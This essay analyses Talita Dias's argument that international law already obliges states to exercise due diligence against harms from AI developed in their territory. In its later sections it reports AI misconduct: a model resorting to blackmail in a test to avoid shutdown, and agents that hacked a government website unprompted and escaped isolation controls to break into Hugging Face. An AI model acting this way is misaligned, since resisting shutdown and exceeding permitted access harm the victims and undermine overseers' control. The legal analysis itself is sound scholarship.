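# Talita Dias on states' duty of due diligence to prevent harms from AI

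## Due diligence in international law and Dias's route from cyber operations to AI

In international law, due diligence is a standard of conduct that requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent, stop or redress certain harms, including those caused by private people and companies. Talita Dias, an international lawyer, argues that states already owe this care when people develop or use artificial intelligence (AI) under their jurisdiction, because the duties come from existing rules that cover any technology. She first developed the argument for cyber operations, such as hacking, with Antonio Coco of the University of Essex. Most objections to it date from the debate over cyber operations.

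Dias took her first law degree in Brazil and her doctorate at Oxford, where she then held research fellowships. She led research on international law and emerging technologies at Chatham House, the London policy institute, and on global AI governance at Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation. According to an April notice from Exeter Law School, *Human Rights Risks of Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), she is now a senior research fellow at the University of Exeter and directs a project on international law and cyber operations in Africa. An earlier biography, RUSI's *Talita Dias*, also lists a senior fellowship at NATO's cyber defence centre, the body behind one of the two central texts in the cyber dispute.

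### Responsibility without attribution

A state answers in law for its own acts. Suppose a criminal gang breaks into a hospital's computers from abroad. To hold a foreign state responsible for the break-in itself, the injured state needs attribution: it must show that the act counts as the foreign state's own, for instance because officials directed the gang. Online, that is hard to prove. Attackers hide behind virtual private networks and forged internet addresses and send their traffic through third countries, as Coco and de Souza Dias (2021), in *Cyber Due Diligence*, point out. (Dias then published under the longer surname.)

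A duty of care offers another route, since a state can breach it by doing nothing. Instead of showing whom the gang worked for, the injured state has to show that the state where the gang operated knew or should have known of the danger and failed to take reasonable steps that were available to it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, reasoned this way in the Tehran Hostages case of 1980, which *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (UNIDIR, 2026) gives as an example. After private militants stormed the US embassy, the court held Iran responsible for failing to protect it, because the authorities knew of the attack and had the means to act. A state that makes a proper effort does not breach the duty, even if the harm still happens.

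International law recognized a duty of due diligence long before computers existed. During the American Civil War, British shipyards built warships for the Confederacy, including the *Alabama*, although Britain was officially neutral. Britain and the United States agreed in an 1871 treaty that neutral states owed due diligence, and in 1872 the arbitrators in the Alabama case found that Britain had fallen short. In the Island of Palmas award of 1928, the arbitrator Max Huber gave the duty a basis that didn't depend on any one treaty. He reasoned that a state which claims exclusive authority over its territory must also protect other states' rights there. In the Trail Smelter award of 1941, arbitrators reasoned similarly about fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the United States, though they required serious harm and clear and convincing evidence of it.

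Ridings (2025), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, finds a common theme in these early decisions of one state, or people under its control, harming another state across a border. Kenny (2023), a critic of Coco and Dias, reads them more narrowly. The Alabama and Trail Smelter tribunals each worked under a treaty between the two parties, and states never generally accepted the Alabama arbitrators' account of what diligence meant. The awards therefore show that the concept is old and recurring, but they don't settle how far it applies without such a treaty.

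### The dispute over a binding cyber rule

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed by consensus that no state should knowingly let anyone use its territory to break international law by means of information technology. The group listed this as a voluntary, non-binding norm, and the General Assembly endorsed its report. In 2017 the Tallinn Manual 2.0 presented nearly the same duty as binding law. The manual is a NATO-sponsored academic study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations. Its Rule 6 requires a state to exercise due diligence so that nobody uses its territory for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them.

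Coco and de Souza Dias open their article by contrasting these two texts. Kenny fairly objects that the two do not carry equal weight. States negotiated the first, while experts wrote the second without a mandate to bind anyone. In 2021, a further group of government experts, which included all five permanent members of the Security Council, kept the voluntary label.

Argentina, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom all voiced doubts about a binding duty in 2020 and 2021. Argentina was the bluntest, telling a UN working group that international law contains no due diligence obligation for cybersecurity. Israel gave the fullest reasons in *Israel's perspective on Key Legal and Practical Issues*, a speech by its deputy attorney general for international law, Schondorf (2020). Customary international law forms when states generally follow a practice and do so because they accept it as law.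 On that basis, Schondorf argued that nobody may simply presume that a customary rule from the physical world applies to cyber operations. One has to check that the old practice is closely related to the new activity, and that states did not accept the rule only for its original setting. He said that in environmental law the state typically controls or at least oversees the harmful activity, as when it regulates a polluting power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. National emergency response teams share warnings across borders, but they do so voluntarily.

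New Zealand was "not yet convinced" that a cyber-specific obligation existed. If one did, it wanted the duty to apply only where a state actually knew of the malicious activity. The British government inferred from states' description of due diligence as a non-binding norm that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule. More broadly, the United States said, in a statement Kenny quotes, that it had not identified the state practice and legal acceptance that would make due diligence a general obligation.

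States also have policy reasons for holding back. Coco and Dias acknowledge that governments may find a detailed duty too burdensome, or may fear that it would lead to more countermeasures, the otherwise unlawful steps an injured state may take in response to a breach. Kenny notes that several governments with strong cyber forces routinely run operations on foreign systems, and treats this practice as inconsistent with a binding duty. That inference seems weak, because a government can hack foreign networks itself and still accept that it must act against private hackers at home.

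### "From label to substance"

In *Cyber Due Diligence*, Coco and de Souza Dias propose to move the debate "from label to substance". They argue that both camps should ask which duties states have to protect others from cyber harm, instead of whether something called due diligence applies in cyberspace. On their account, due diligence is the level of care required by many separate rules, not a rule in itself. Together these rules form a "patchwork" of protective obligations.

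They find four sets of such duties that matter online. The first is the Corfu Channel principle, from a 1949 ICJ judgment about mines in Albanian waters, under which a state must not knowingly let its territory be used against other states' rights. The second, the no-harm principle, concerns significant cross-border harm. The other two come from human rights law and the law of armed conflict. They argue that all four apply to cyber operations by default unless states have agreed on an exception, and they find no sign of one. They can therefore leave open whether a general principle of due diligence exists and whether states have made a special rule for cyberspace. They also cite supportive statements from France, Finland, the Netherlands, Japan and about ten other states, which they think outweigh the doubts of four others.

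Dias, Coco and Dapo Akande returned to the question in 2022 in *Drawing the Cyber Baseline*. They conceded that most states had not yet given any view on how international law applies to these technologies. But they rejected the kind of inference the British government had drawn, arguing that states do not cancel an existing binding rule by repeating it as a policy recommendation.

The patchwork argument answers New Zealand and the United Kingdom, because both governments' stated doubts were about a rule specific to cyberspace, which the argument doesn't need. It is much weaker against Israel, because Schondorf challenged the presumption that customary rules apply to cyberspace. Coco and Dias put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that cyberspace is exempt, while Israel puts it on anyone who claims that a customary rule applies there.

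Kenny makes the same point with a different argument. He agrees with the two authors that diligence always belongs to some underlying rule, but he denies that the Corfu Channel and no-harm principles are such rules outside their original settings. In his reading, Albania had to warn British ships because they had a right of innocent passage through the channel, and the no-harm rule belongs to environmental law. He adds that the ICJ, in its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, warned against generalising from one duty of prevention to another.

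These arguments are not equally strong. In the Corfu Channel passage that Kenny himself quotes, the judges listed the duty about territory as a separate principle, alongside the freedom of maritime communication. The 2007 warning was that the content of a duty to prevent varies between instruments, and Coco and Dias agree. Kenny has the stronger argument on the no-harm principle, since the ICJ has developed that rule in environmental cases. The clearest official text that Coco and Dias offer for extending it to the internet is a non-binding, regional recommendation from the Council of Europe in 2011. Kenny also reports that no state is known to have acted against cyber operations because it thought due diligence legally required it to.

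The reply therefore leaves a separate dispute about each duty, and it is stronger for some duties than for others. It is hard to deny that human rights treaties bind their parties whatever tool causes the harm, or that the law of armed conflict covers cyber attacks in a war. But human rights treaties protect only people within a state's jurisdiction, and the law of armed conflict, as Kenny notes, leaves out the great majority of cyber operations, which happen in peacetime. Most harm that one state suffers from another's territory would fall under the Corfu Channel and no-harm principles, the two whose scope is in doubt.

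### States and the International Law Commission in 2025 and 2026

Governments have not closed the gap since. In 2025, as a UN working group was finishing five years of cyber talks, Digital Watch reported that the EU, Switzerland, Canada and others had complained that the draft did not adequately reflect their discussions of due diligence. A state can want the subject in the text without accepting a binding duty. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, an entry in an online guide to cyber law, lists Canada among the states that have framed it as a voluntary norm. In June 2026 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, still counted the duty's legal status among the open questions, along with what the duty requires states to do, what they must know for it to apply, and what harm triggers it.

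In 2025, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law, took up due diligence as a topic of its own and appointed Penelope Ridings to lead the work (International Law Commission, *Due diligence in international law*, 2025). In her original proposal (Ridings, 2024, in *La diligence due en droit international*), she lists the development of AI among the new fields where due diligence is relevant.

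Some of Ridings's findings support Dias. She told European government lawyers in September 2025 that due diligence appears in state practice both as a standard attached to other duties and as a primary obligation, as in Corfu Channel, and that states' statements about cyberspace had revived the second form. Ridings also drew on the ICJ's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which called the standard "stringent" and held that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private emitters. A duty of diligence to regulate private companies' emissions is close to a duty to regulate private AI developers. But the opinion concerned the climate, and the judges did not address the general legal character of due diligence. In a later lecture, Ridings asked whether they had made possible a general duty not to harm other states' rights and interests, or had confined diligence to its role as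 a standard within other rules.

The Commission is unlikely to answer that question soon. Its members debated Ridings's first report in July 2026. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, Oyarzábal (2026), a member of the Commission, agreed with her that a categorical position would be premature. He also cautioned against using environmental law as the template for all other fields, a concern similar to Israel's and Kenny's. According to Ridings, in *International Law Commission*, the General Assembly's legal committee is scheduled to take up the report from 26 October 2026, and states have been asked for examples of their practice to inform a second report.

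### Carrying the argument to AI

Dias's main work on AI and due diligence, again written with Coco, is *Handle with Care* (Coco and Dias 2024), a chapter in a handbook on warfare and AI. It applies the same four sets of duties to the design, development and deployment of AI and recommends measures such as testing and human oversight. Coco and Dias wrote it in July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT made general-purpose chatbots familiar. In January 2024 Dias and Rashmin Sagoo published a short article on the wider legal framework, *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty*, in Just Security. Dias has since written on her own about AI agents, systems that pursue goals by taking actions with little supervision, and about AI assurance, which means assessing whether a system is trustworthy. Exeter announced a May 2026 talk by her on the human rights risks of agents.

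Extending the argument from cyber operations to AI depends on the premise that international law is technology-neutral, meaning that its rules govern conduct whatever tools people use. Dias and Sagoo cite the ICJ's view that the ban on the use of force and the law of armed conflict apply to all weapons, whatever the technology behind them. They acknowledge that some rules concern a particular technology, such as radio broadcasting, but argue that most are general enough for lawyers to interpret for new circumstances if they understand what is distinctive about AI, such as its speed and scale.

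This is also why Dias and Sagoo do not assume that a new AI treaty is needed. They think states should first work out what existing law requires, and only then ask whether it leaves gaps or needs more detail. Treaties are slow, and the technology may outrun them. Dias and Sagoo also see a risk that governments seeking consensus would weaken standards that already bind them. The Just Security article does not reject a treaty, but on that subject it mostly lists questions for states to answer first.

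Technological neutrality answers the objection that AI is too new for the old rules, but it can't show that a given rule was general to begin with. That was the main dispute over the Corfu Channel and no-harm principles. Anyone who sided with Israel on cyber operations could ask for the same proof for AI, where states have had less time to develop practice.

Israel's reasoning may nonetheless lead to a different conclusion for AI. Schondorf did not apply it to AI, but he contrasted a power plant that a government can oversee with a network that nobody runs as a whole. Dias and Sagoo describe AI as concentrated in the hands of a few, and a handful of large developers, each with offices and data centres in a known jurisdiction, look more like the power plant. The comparison is weaker once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download and run, because its users are then as scattered as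 hackers.

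## Which duties a state owes when AI under its jurisdiction may cause harm

In their 2024 chapter, Coco and Dias ask what the four sets of duties from the cyber debate require when companies, agencies or individuals under a state's jurisdiction build or use AI. One event can engage several of these duties, but each protects different people against different harms, and the point at which a state breaches them varies.

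| Duty | Whom it protects | What harm it covers | When a state breaches it, according to Coco and Dias | One of their AI examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corfu Channel principle | Other states, including the rights of their nationals | Acts contrary to another state's rights | When it fails to take care and such an act then occurs | Foreign actors exploit social media algorithms to spread election disinformation |
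| No-harm principle | People, property and the environment in other states | Significant cross-border harm, even from lawful activity | When harm occurs and the state of origin does not compensate the victim | A test of AI-powered robots in one state does damage in another |
| Human rights law | People within the state's jurisdiction | Foreseeable violations by third parties | When it does not take reasonable steps (they name no later moment) | Private firms filter job applicants with biased data |
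| Law of armed conflict | Mainly civilians | Violations of that law and dangers from military operations | For the duty to ensure respect, when a violation occurs | Armed forces rely on image recognition to identify targets |

### Acts against another state's rights

The Corfu Channel principle sets no minimum level of damage. As Coco and de Souza Dias read it in 2021, an act can fall under the principle without doing physical damage or even crossing a border, and a private group can commit it. Briefly defacing a minor government website falls outside the principle only because it may not infringe any right of the other state, so the principle's reach depends on what rights states have.

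Disinformation is the main example involving AI. Foreign states and other groups have allegedly exploited social media recommendation algorithms to spread falsehoods about elections and COVID-19 treatments. Coco and Dias write that such campaigns undermined the target states' right to non-intervention and their populations' rights to self-determination, health and free participation in elections.

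The non-intervention claim is doubtful because that rule prohibits coercion, as Dias notes in a 2025 Just Security post, *Governing AI Agents Globally*. The clear cases in the 2021 article were interference with ballot counting and national banking systems. A false post that persuades voters doesn't obviously coerce anyone, though a campaign that kept people from the polls by spreading the wrong election date would come closer to coercion.

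Coco and Dias also cite Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy whose data-mining software extracted confidential information about people in other countries. Privacy is a right of individuals, but they bring it under the principle by counting the rights of a state's nationals among the rights of the state. Huber did something similar in the Island of Palmas award, but, as Ridings summarises it, he was concerned with foreigners inside the territory of the state that owed the duty. The people whose data Cambridge Analytica took were abroad, so Huber's reasoning would have to be extended to cover them.

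The principle would cover more AI incidents if states also have a distinct right to respect for their sovereignty. Tsvetelina van Benthem examines the corresponding obligation in a 2026 post on the blog EJIL: Talk!, *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty*. Following the Tallinn Manual, she says a state can violate it by infringing another state's territorial integrity, or by interfering with or usurping its inherently governmental functions. She suggests that the obligation may apply differently once states treat AI systems as critical infrastructure, as the UK did with data centres in 2024. She assumes for her analysis that the obligation exists in customary law, which some dispute.

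Van Benthem also asks what happens when an AI system interferes with a state's sovereignty although nobody wanted or predicted it. She mentions an incident that came to light in late September 2026, in which an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website without instructions or authorisation. Coco and Dias wrote their chapter years earlier, but their reading of the Corfu Channel principle suggests how a lawyer could approach such a case. If the agent ran in the United States, Australia would have to name a right that the intrusion infringed and show that the US government knew or should have known of the danger. It would not have to show that the US government ordered the intrusion. Disruption of a public service would make a better claim than copying files, which some lawyers think does not infringe sovereignty.

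There is also disagreement about when the duty begins. The Tallinn experts thought that it covers only operations under way or imminent. Applied to AI, their view would let a state ignore a dangerous model during training and testing, and would leave it little time to stop an agent that finishes its work in minutes. Coco and de Souza Dias reply that the duty includes prevention. The experts were worried about feasibility and privacy, but a duty of reasonable effort never requires the impossible, and states must respect human rights while they carry it out. This answers the practical worry, but it doesn't settle whether the ICJ meant to include prevention in its 1949 Corfu Channel judgment, because the mines in that case had already been laid.

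### Harm without a violated right

The no-harm principle applies even if nobody has violated a right. It covers significant harm in another state. In its 2001 articles on prevention, the International Law Commission described "significant" as more than "detectable" but not necessarily "serious" or "substantial". The probability of harm counts along with its size, so the principle also covers an activity with a small chance of causing disaster. Besides the robots, Coco and Dias apply the principle to the use of AI to steal private data and to disinformation aimed at another state's population.

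If the principle extends beyond environmental law, which critics such as Kenny deny, it easily covers robots that injure people across a border. Applying it to stolen data and false stories raises another problem, because the Commission limited its articles to physical uses of territory that have physical effects across a border.

Coco and de Souza Dias point out that the Commission set this limit to keep the topic within "a manageable scope". A limit that drafters adopt for convenience doesn't show whether customary law stops at the same place or goes further, so the two authors need evidence of what states have accepted.

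The chapter gives three examples of non-physical harm, all from surveys by the UN Secretariat: revenue lost when a boundary is drawn, "anxiety" about potential nuclear damage, and the cost of relocating a population. None resembles a disinformation campaign. The anxiety, and presumably the relocation costs, result from a physical danger, which suggests that a state may be responsible for the non-physical consequences of a physical hazard. The lost-revenue example comes from one judge's separate opinion in a dispute over the North Sea continental shelf. It concerns where a boundary runs, which has little to do with harmful activity on either side of it.

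Coco and Dias also quote Robert Quentin-Baxter, who led the Commission's early work on the subject. He wrote in 1983 that nobody had intended to reduce the topic to ecology "or to any other subcategory of activities involving the physical uses of territory". This counts against the claim that the rule is purely environmental. But it also seems to count against applying the rule to non-physical harm, since Quentin-Baxter apparently thought the whole topic was physical uses of territory, with ecology as one part.

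Their better evidence concerns harm caused by words alone. They trace the principle partly to old disputes over hostile propaganda, and they cite a 1936 convention on broadcasting. It requires its parties to ensure that transmissions from their territory do not incite war or damage international understanding through incorrect statements. But the convention binds only the states that joined it, and a sceptic could say those states needed a treaty because customary law did not already cover the matter.

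This evidence only weakly supports extending the duty to disinformation. The argument is stronger when an AI system disables a hospital's computers or a power grid abroad, because people there suffer physical effects even though the means were digital.

The International Law Commission could still help Dias's argument. Oyarzábal noted in July 2026 that several states had argued before the ICJ for a duty that extends beyond environmental harm. He suggested treating the no-harm rule as the broad foundation and the prevention principle as its environmental version, which applies only to significant harm. If the Commission adopts that scheme, the no-harm rule will no longer depend on environmental law. But it will also lose the threshold that Coco and Dias attribute to it, leaving open how much non-environmental harm is enough to trigger the duty.

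### When a state is in breach

A state can be obliged to take care long before it breaches that obligation. Coco and Dias hold that a state breaches the Corfu Channel principle only once an act against another state's rights takes place. They rely on the ICJ's 2007 genocide judgment, in which the court held that a state violates the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs. In 2021 they acknowledged that this makes the principle an obligation "without sanction" until harm follows, and they cited a scholar who disagrees. They add a second condition for breach of the no-harm principle, that the state of origin fails to compensate the victim.

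Suppose a government lets a company release a dangerous model without testing it, and by luck no one is harmed. On this view, the government has breached neither of the two general duties. Other states can ask it to be more careful, but they cannot hold it responsible under either duty. If the lack of care were itself a breach, they could hold it responsible before anyone is hurt. The difference matters most for rare disasters, because responsibility that begins after the disaster comes too late to prevent it.

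A law clinic took the opposite view in Roma Tre University's *Due Diligence Obligations of States Cooperating in Migration Management* (2025), reasoning that a state can be responsible even if no harm follows because these are obligations of conduct. The clinic was writing about human rights and migration, but the ICJ's climate opinion carries more weight and directly concerns the prevention of cross-border harm. According to Ridings, the court held that a state that does not exercise due diligence in preventing significant environmental harm "commits an internationally wrongful act entailing its responsibility".

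That wording treats the lack of care itself as the wrong. It may not defeat the authors' view of the Corfu Channel principle, because climate damage was already under way and the court did not need to decide what follows when no damage occurs. But it counts heavily against the compensation condition, because the court described the failure of diligence as wrongful without first asking whether the state had paid compensation.

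The compensation condition is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter. It comes from liability for lawful but harmful activities, which requires damage but not fault. If a state must pay whenever AI in its territory does significant harm, then careful states must pay too, and the duty is no longer one of effort. Coco and Dias take this position in one sentence, calling states "liable for any use of AI in their territory" that causes such harm, but elsewhere they limit the duty to what is feasible. And if payment prevents a breach, a rich state can be careless without ever breaching the duty, as long as it pays. States also have no settled way to decide how much to pay. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes compensation and liability as poorly developed areas of AI governance, particularly for harm that crosses borders.

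If a state breaches its duty only when harm occurs, proving the breach also requires proving causation. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes factual causation, where the harm would not have happened otherwise, from legal causation, where the link is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. A state that blames foreign disinformation for an election result would struggle to prove either.

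Coco and de Souza Dias argue in their 2021 article that a state must have the minimum machinery of government needed to exercise care, and that this is probably an obligation of result. On that view, a state without any such machinery is in breach even if no one has been harmed. A possible compromise is to accept this but still require harm before finding a breach of the wider duty to prevent.

### People at home and abroad

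Human rights law protects individuals, so it also covers harm within a state's own borders. States must not violate rights with their own AI, and they must protect people within their jurisdiction from others who use it, including companies and foreign states. For instance, employers, universities and lenders may use AI to judge applicants by indirect indicators such as their address or shopping habits.

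Most human rights allow limits that are necessary and proportionate. Coco and Dias argue that AI often fails this test because it assesses people by data about others or by features with no causal link to the question, as when a lender infers creditworthiness from someone's browsing history. Where a state cannot prevent a violation, it must still limit the damage and provide redress. For the right to life, it must also actively look for possible violations, investigate them and punish those responsible.

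The UN human rights office reached a similar position in 2026. In a report to the Human Rights Council, the office said states must regulate private actors throughout the AI supply chain, from developers to data brokers, according to CADE's summary, *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*. The office also called for international cooperation on cross-border risks.

A state's duties to people in other countries are less certain. Suppose a company in one country runs an AI service that violates the privacy of users in another. The company's home state has power over the company but not the users. As Roma Tre University's clinic explains, influence over the source of a risk can be enough to trigger a duty of diligence. Human rights jurisdiction, however, depends on control over the people who hold the rights.

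Coco and Dias try to close this gap with a functional test, citing the UN Human Rights Committee's 2018 comment on the right to life. Under the test, a state has obligations abroad to the extent that it controls whether people there can enjoy a right. In the chapter they say that this "arguably" extends a state's duty not to violate rights itself abroad, but they do not claim the same for the duty to protect people from third parties, which is the relevant duty for private AI developers. By 2025 Dias had gone further, writing that states must both refrain from and prevent human rights harms from AI agents "within and arguably beyond their borders".

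Some practice supports Dias, though her "arguably" seems right. According to Oyarzábal, human rights bodies increasingly hold that states must regulate businesses to prevent violations abroad, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has expanded its notion of effective control. He also says the legal basis of this regulatory duty is unsettled. The functional test would work best for a company that runs its model on servers at home, because the home state can order the company to change the service. It would work badly for a model that people abroad have already downloaded. It could also make one government answerable to every user of a popular system, which many governments would probably resist.

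### Armed conflict

The law of armed conflict imposes some duties in peacetime. Under the Geneva Conventions, every state must ensure respect for that law, including by private parties and foreign forces that it can reasonably influence. A state that sells an AI targeting system must therefore take care over how the buyer will use it. During hostilities, armed forces must do everything feasible to verify their targets, and must call off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military. They must also protect their own civilians from the effects of attacks, for example by warning them about the dangers of autonomous weapons.

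Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to review whether a new weapon is lawful when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. The review covers the weapon's normal or expected use, which is hard to predict for a system that learns. Coco and Dias argue that AI weapons without human control are likely to fail a diligent review. Since the duty is to carry out the review, a state that skips it would seem to breach Article 36 before anyone fires the weapon. Many lawyers regard Article 36 as customary law, but if they are wrong, it binds only the parties to the Protocol.

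### AI agents and the word "arguably"

Coco and Dias wrote in the chapter that at least two general duties "require states to exercise due diligence" in developing and deploying AI. In her Just Security post, Dias wrote that international law "arguably imposes a duty" of care on states that allow people to develop and deploy AI agents in their territory. She was cautious only about the cross-border duties, whose scope governments and scholars dispute. She stated without qualification that states may not themselves use agents to undermine another state's sovereignty and that they have human rights duties at home.

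Dias's policy paper from the same year, Partnership on AI's *AI Agents & Global Governance*, is firmer in summary, where it lists preventing cross-border harm among governments' existing obligations without saying "arguably". This does not necessarily mean she has changed her mind. The more cautious wording, with "arguably", describes the law more accurately.

The paper applies the analysis to systems that can operate other software and run code. Partnership on AI lists election interference and disruption of critical infrastructure among the threats that agents could amplify across borders, and unclear liability and weak enforcement among the remaining gaps. In the post, Dias gives the example of an agent that mistakenly creates a security weakness in a program while writing code. She applies the duty of care to malfunction as well as misuse, and to harm to companies and individuals in other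 countries as well as to states.

The problem of non-physical harm is less serious for some malfunctions, because a failed power grid is much closer than disinformation to what the International Law Commission had in mind. But malfunctions fit the Corfu Channel principle poorly. The ICJ spoke of a state letting others use its territory for acts contrary to another state's rights, and it is not obvious that a coding error is such an act. The no-harm principle is the more natural basis for a claim because it covers accidents in lawful activities, but its application outside environmental law is harder to establish than that of the Corfu Channel principle.

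## What a state must foresee and how much care it must take

Due diligence requires effort rather than success, so whether a government was careless depends on what it knew or should have foreseen and how much it could reasonably have done. Coco and de Souza Dias used both ideas in their 2021 account of cyber operations, in which states must make their best efforts against "known or foreseeable" harms. Harms from AI are harder to foresee because even developers often can't predict what a system will do.

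### What a state has to know

The Corfu Channel principle applies only to a state that "knowingly" allows the use of its territory. Coco and Dias take this to include constructive as well as actual knowledge. Officials have actual knowledge if they are aware that an act against another state's rights is coming from their territory, and constructive knowledge if they were unaware but should have known in the circumstances, for instance because they ignored a warning. New Zealand's test would exclude constructive knowledge.

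The 1949 judgment supports the wider reading up to a point. The judges wrote that control over territory does not by itself show that a state knew, or ought to have known, of an unlawful act there. They held Albania responsible because it had watched the channel so closely that nobody could have laid the mines without its knowledge. An injured state therefore needs some evidence of what the other government could have seen.

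The no-harm principle has a lower threshold. According to Coco and Dias, the mere existence of a risk can trigger it. They rely on the International Law Commission, which wrote that new scientific knowledge can reveal a risk and so give rise to the duty, and that states must keep up with technological change. A government that has never heard of a particular project may still have this duty if the science shows that projects of that kind are dangerous.

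Under human rights law, a state must protect people from violations that are objectively foreseeable, even if no official foresaw them. Coco and Dias apply the same test to the duty to ensure respect for the law of armed conflict. The human rights authorities they cite differ on how specific the danger must be. In Osman v. United Kingdom (1998), the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the police knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person's life. The UN Human Rights Committee's 2018 comment on the right to life refers more broadly to reasonably foreseeable threats. The European Court designed its test for police protection of individuals, so the committee's wording seems a better fit for regulating an industry.

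### How much care is reasonable

A state with the required knowledge must do what is reasonable given its capacity. A small government with few technical staff would not have to supervise developers as closely as the United States could. Coco and Dias say that if a state can only regulate a technology company and hold it to account for violations, it must do that much. Every state must have a minimum machinery of government, so a state cannot escape the duty by having no way to investigate or enforce anything. It is unclear how much AI expertise that minimum includes.

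A state must also take more care when the possible harm is more serious. The Alabama arbitrators' contested formula required diligence in exact proportion to the risk. The International Law Commission considers both the probability and the size of the harm, so a small chance of disaster can require as much care as a high chance of significant harm. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 10,000 people and a 50% chance of killing 20 both have an expected toll of ten deaths, though the Commission does not prescribe this calculation.

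Coco and Dias apply this reasoning to autonomous weapons and to AI that controls power systems, particularly in nuclear facilities. They write that even the slightest chance of malfunction in these uses requires "the utmost care". Since they also believe that every machine-learning application has some chance of malfunction, the level of care for these uses depends only on how bad the disaster could be. That is defensible for a nuclear plant but would be a poor guide for general-purpose models, because someone can always imagine a way for such a model to cause a catastrophe. For those models, evidence about how likely the harm is has to matter more.

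### Unpredictability as notice

Coco and Dias argue that governments cannot use AI's unpredictability as an excuse for doing nothing, even when developers can't predict what a system will do. Machine-learning systems rely on statistical patterns in past data, and no dataset covers every situation a system may meet. The systems also lack common sense, so a self-driving car can mistake lines of de-icing salt for lane markings. Because such failures are well documented, governments already know that AI behaves unpredictably. In their view, this knowledge puts governments on notice of the likely risks.

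The argument has an obvious attraction. If unpredictability were an excuse, states would owe the least care for the systems that developers understand least.

As an example, Coco and Dias imagine that state A allows companies based there to use facial recognition software on ethnic groups in state B that the developers did not train it to recognise. Coco and Dias conclude that state A should have known that this use could undermine the rights of state B and its nationals.

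The example is persuasive because the evidence behind it is specific. Researchers had found that several image recognition systems, including products from IBM, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon, were significantly worse at recognising the faces of women and people who were not white. A government aware of that research could tell which groups would suffer more errors, though not which individuals. But the example assumes that state A knew, or should have known, what its companies were doing in state B, and a real claimant would have to prove this. A government may know about a defect without knowing that anyone is exporting the product.

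In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, Oweke writes that cancer-detection systems trained on data from high-income countries continue to misdiagnose patients in the Global South because the data did not represent darker skin tones and different disease profiles. Here too, a state can foresee the type of error and who will suffer from it. A missed cancer is also a physical injury, so it is easier to bring under the no-harm principle than a violation of privacy.

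### How specific the notice must be

Coco and Dias go beyond their example when they write that a state may have constructive knowledge of "any harm ensuing" from the use of AI outside its training data. General notice that AI can fail isn't knowledge of every harm that follows. By their own account, someone can know in general what triggers an autonomous weapon without knowing which people or objects will set it off. A state also learns little about how likely a system is to hurt anyone from knowing that it is unpredictable.

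The facts of Corfu Channel suggest a workable standard for how specific a state's knowledge must be. Albania knew about the minefield, and it didn't need to know which ships would hit the mines. By analogy, a government must have reason to know of a particular hazard, such as a laboratory that tests hacking agents behind weak barriers, but it need not foresee which hospital or company an AI system will harm. Knowing only that AI sometimes fails is more like knowing that mines exist. If that were enough, the requirement that a state "knowingly" allow harm would be met for every AI accident on its territory.

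General notice matters more under the no-harm principle, which requires only a known risk. Such notice gives a state a reason to find out which systems in its territory could do serious damage. What the state learns, or would have learned from a reasonable inquiry, can count as knowledge of a particular hazard under the Corfu Channel principle. The argument from unpredictability is therefore strongest as a reason to investigate. Knowledge and effort are hard to separate here because what a government should have known depends on how thoroughly it should have investigated.

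### General-purpose models and agents

Coco and Dias wrote in 2021 that virtually all existing AI was narrow, meaning that each system performed specific tasks. One could compare such a system's task with its training data to tell whether a use fell outside that data. Developers now train general-purpose models on enormous, varied datasets, and people use them for tasks that nobody listed in advance. A state has notice of almost everything if any request that differs from the training examples counts as outside the data, but of almost nothing if only a wholly unfamiliar subject does.

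The test also rests on the assumption that AI does harm by failing at unfamiliar tasks. But an agent may break into a computer because its developer trained it well and it is good at hacking. For such systems, it makes more sense to ask what the model has access to and what evaluations and earlier incidents have revealed about its abilities and behaviour. This change is compatible with the paper's human rights argument, since objective foreseeability does not depend on the limits of a dataset. In her 2025 Just Security post, Dias cites such evidence, including Anthropic's report that its Claude Opus 4 model had resorted to blackmail in a test to avoid being shut down.

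In the same post, Dias seems to suggest otherwise when she writes that state responsibility "usually arises for foreseeable harms", and not for agents' "perhaps unpredictable actions". She concludes that international accountability for the harms of agents "is not a given".

This seems to qualify the earlier argument rather than reverse it. The chapter denied that unpredictability excuses inaction, and a state can be obliged to act without being responsible for everything that later goes wrong. A type of harm can also be foreseeable when the details of the action are not. Tests may show that an agent tends to get around restrictions, for example, even if nobody can predict which website it will enter. In the same post, Dias also applies the duty of care to malfunctions, which would make little sense if she thought the duty never covered unpredictable behaviour. The sentence does conflict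 with the chapter's broad phrase about "any harm ensuing", and on that point the later position is more convincing.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The 2026 incidents involving AI agents show what these distinctions mean in practice. Neither Coco nor Dias has made the application that follows.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when the models got past the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities, and it described their actions as unintended. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleged in its complaint that the intrusion involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days.

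It is doubtful that anyone outside the United States was harmed. Hugging Face, based in New York, said the agents accessed five customer datasets, but OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data. Xinhua reports no foreign victim. Without a foreign victim, the United States has breached neither the Corfu Channel principle nor the no-harm principle, however careless it may have been. If the datasets held personal information about people in the United States, the country's human rights duties towards them could still apply.

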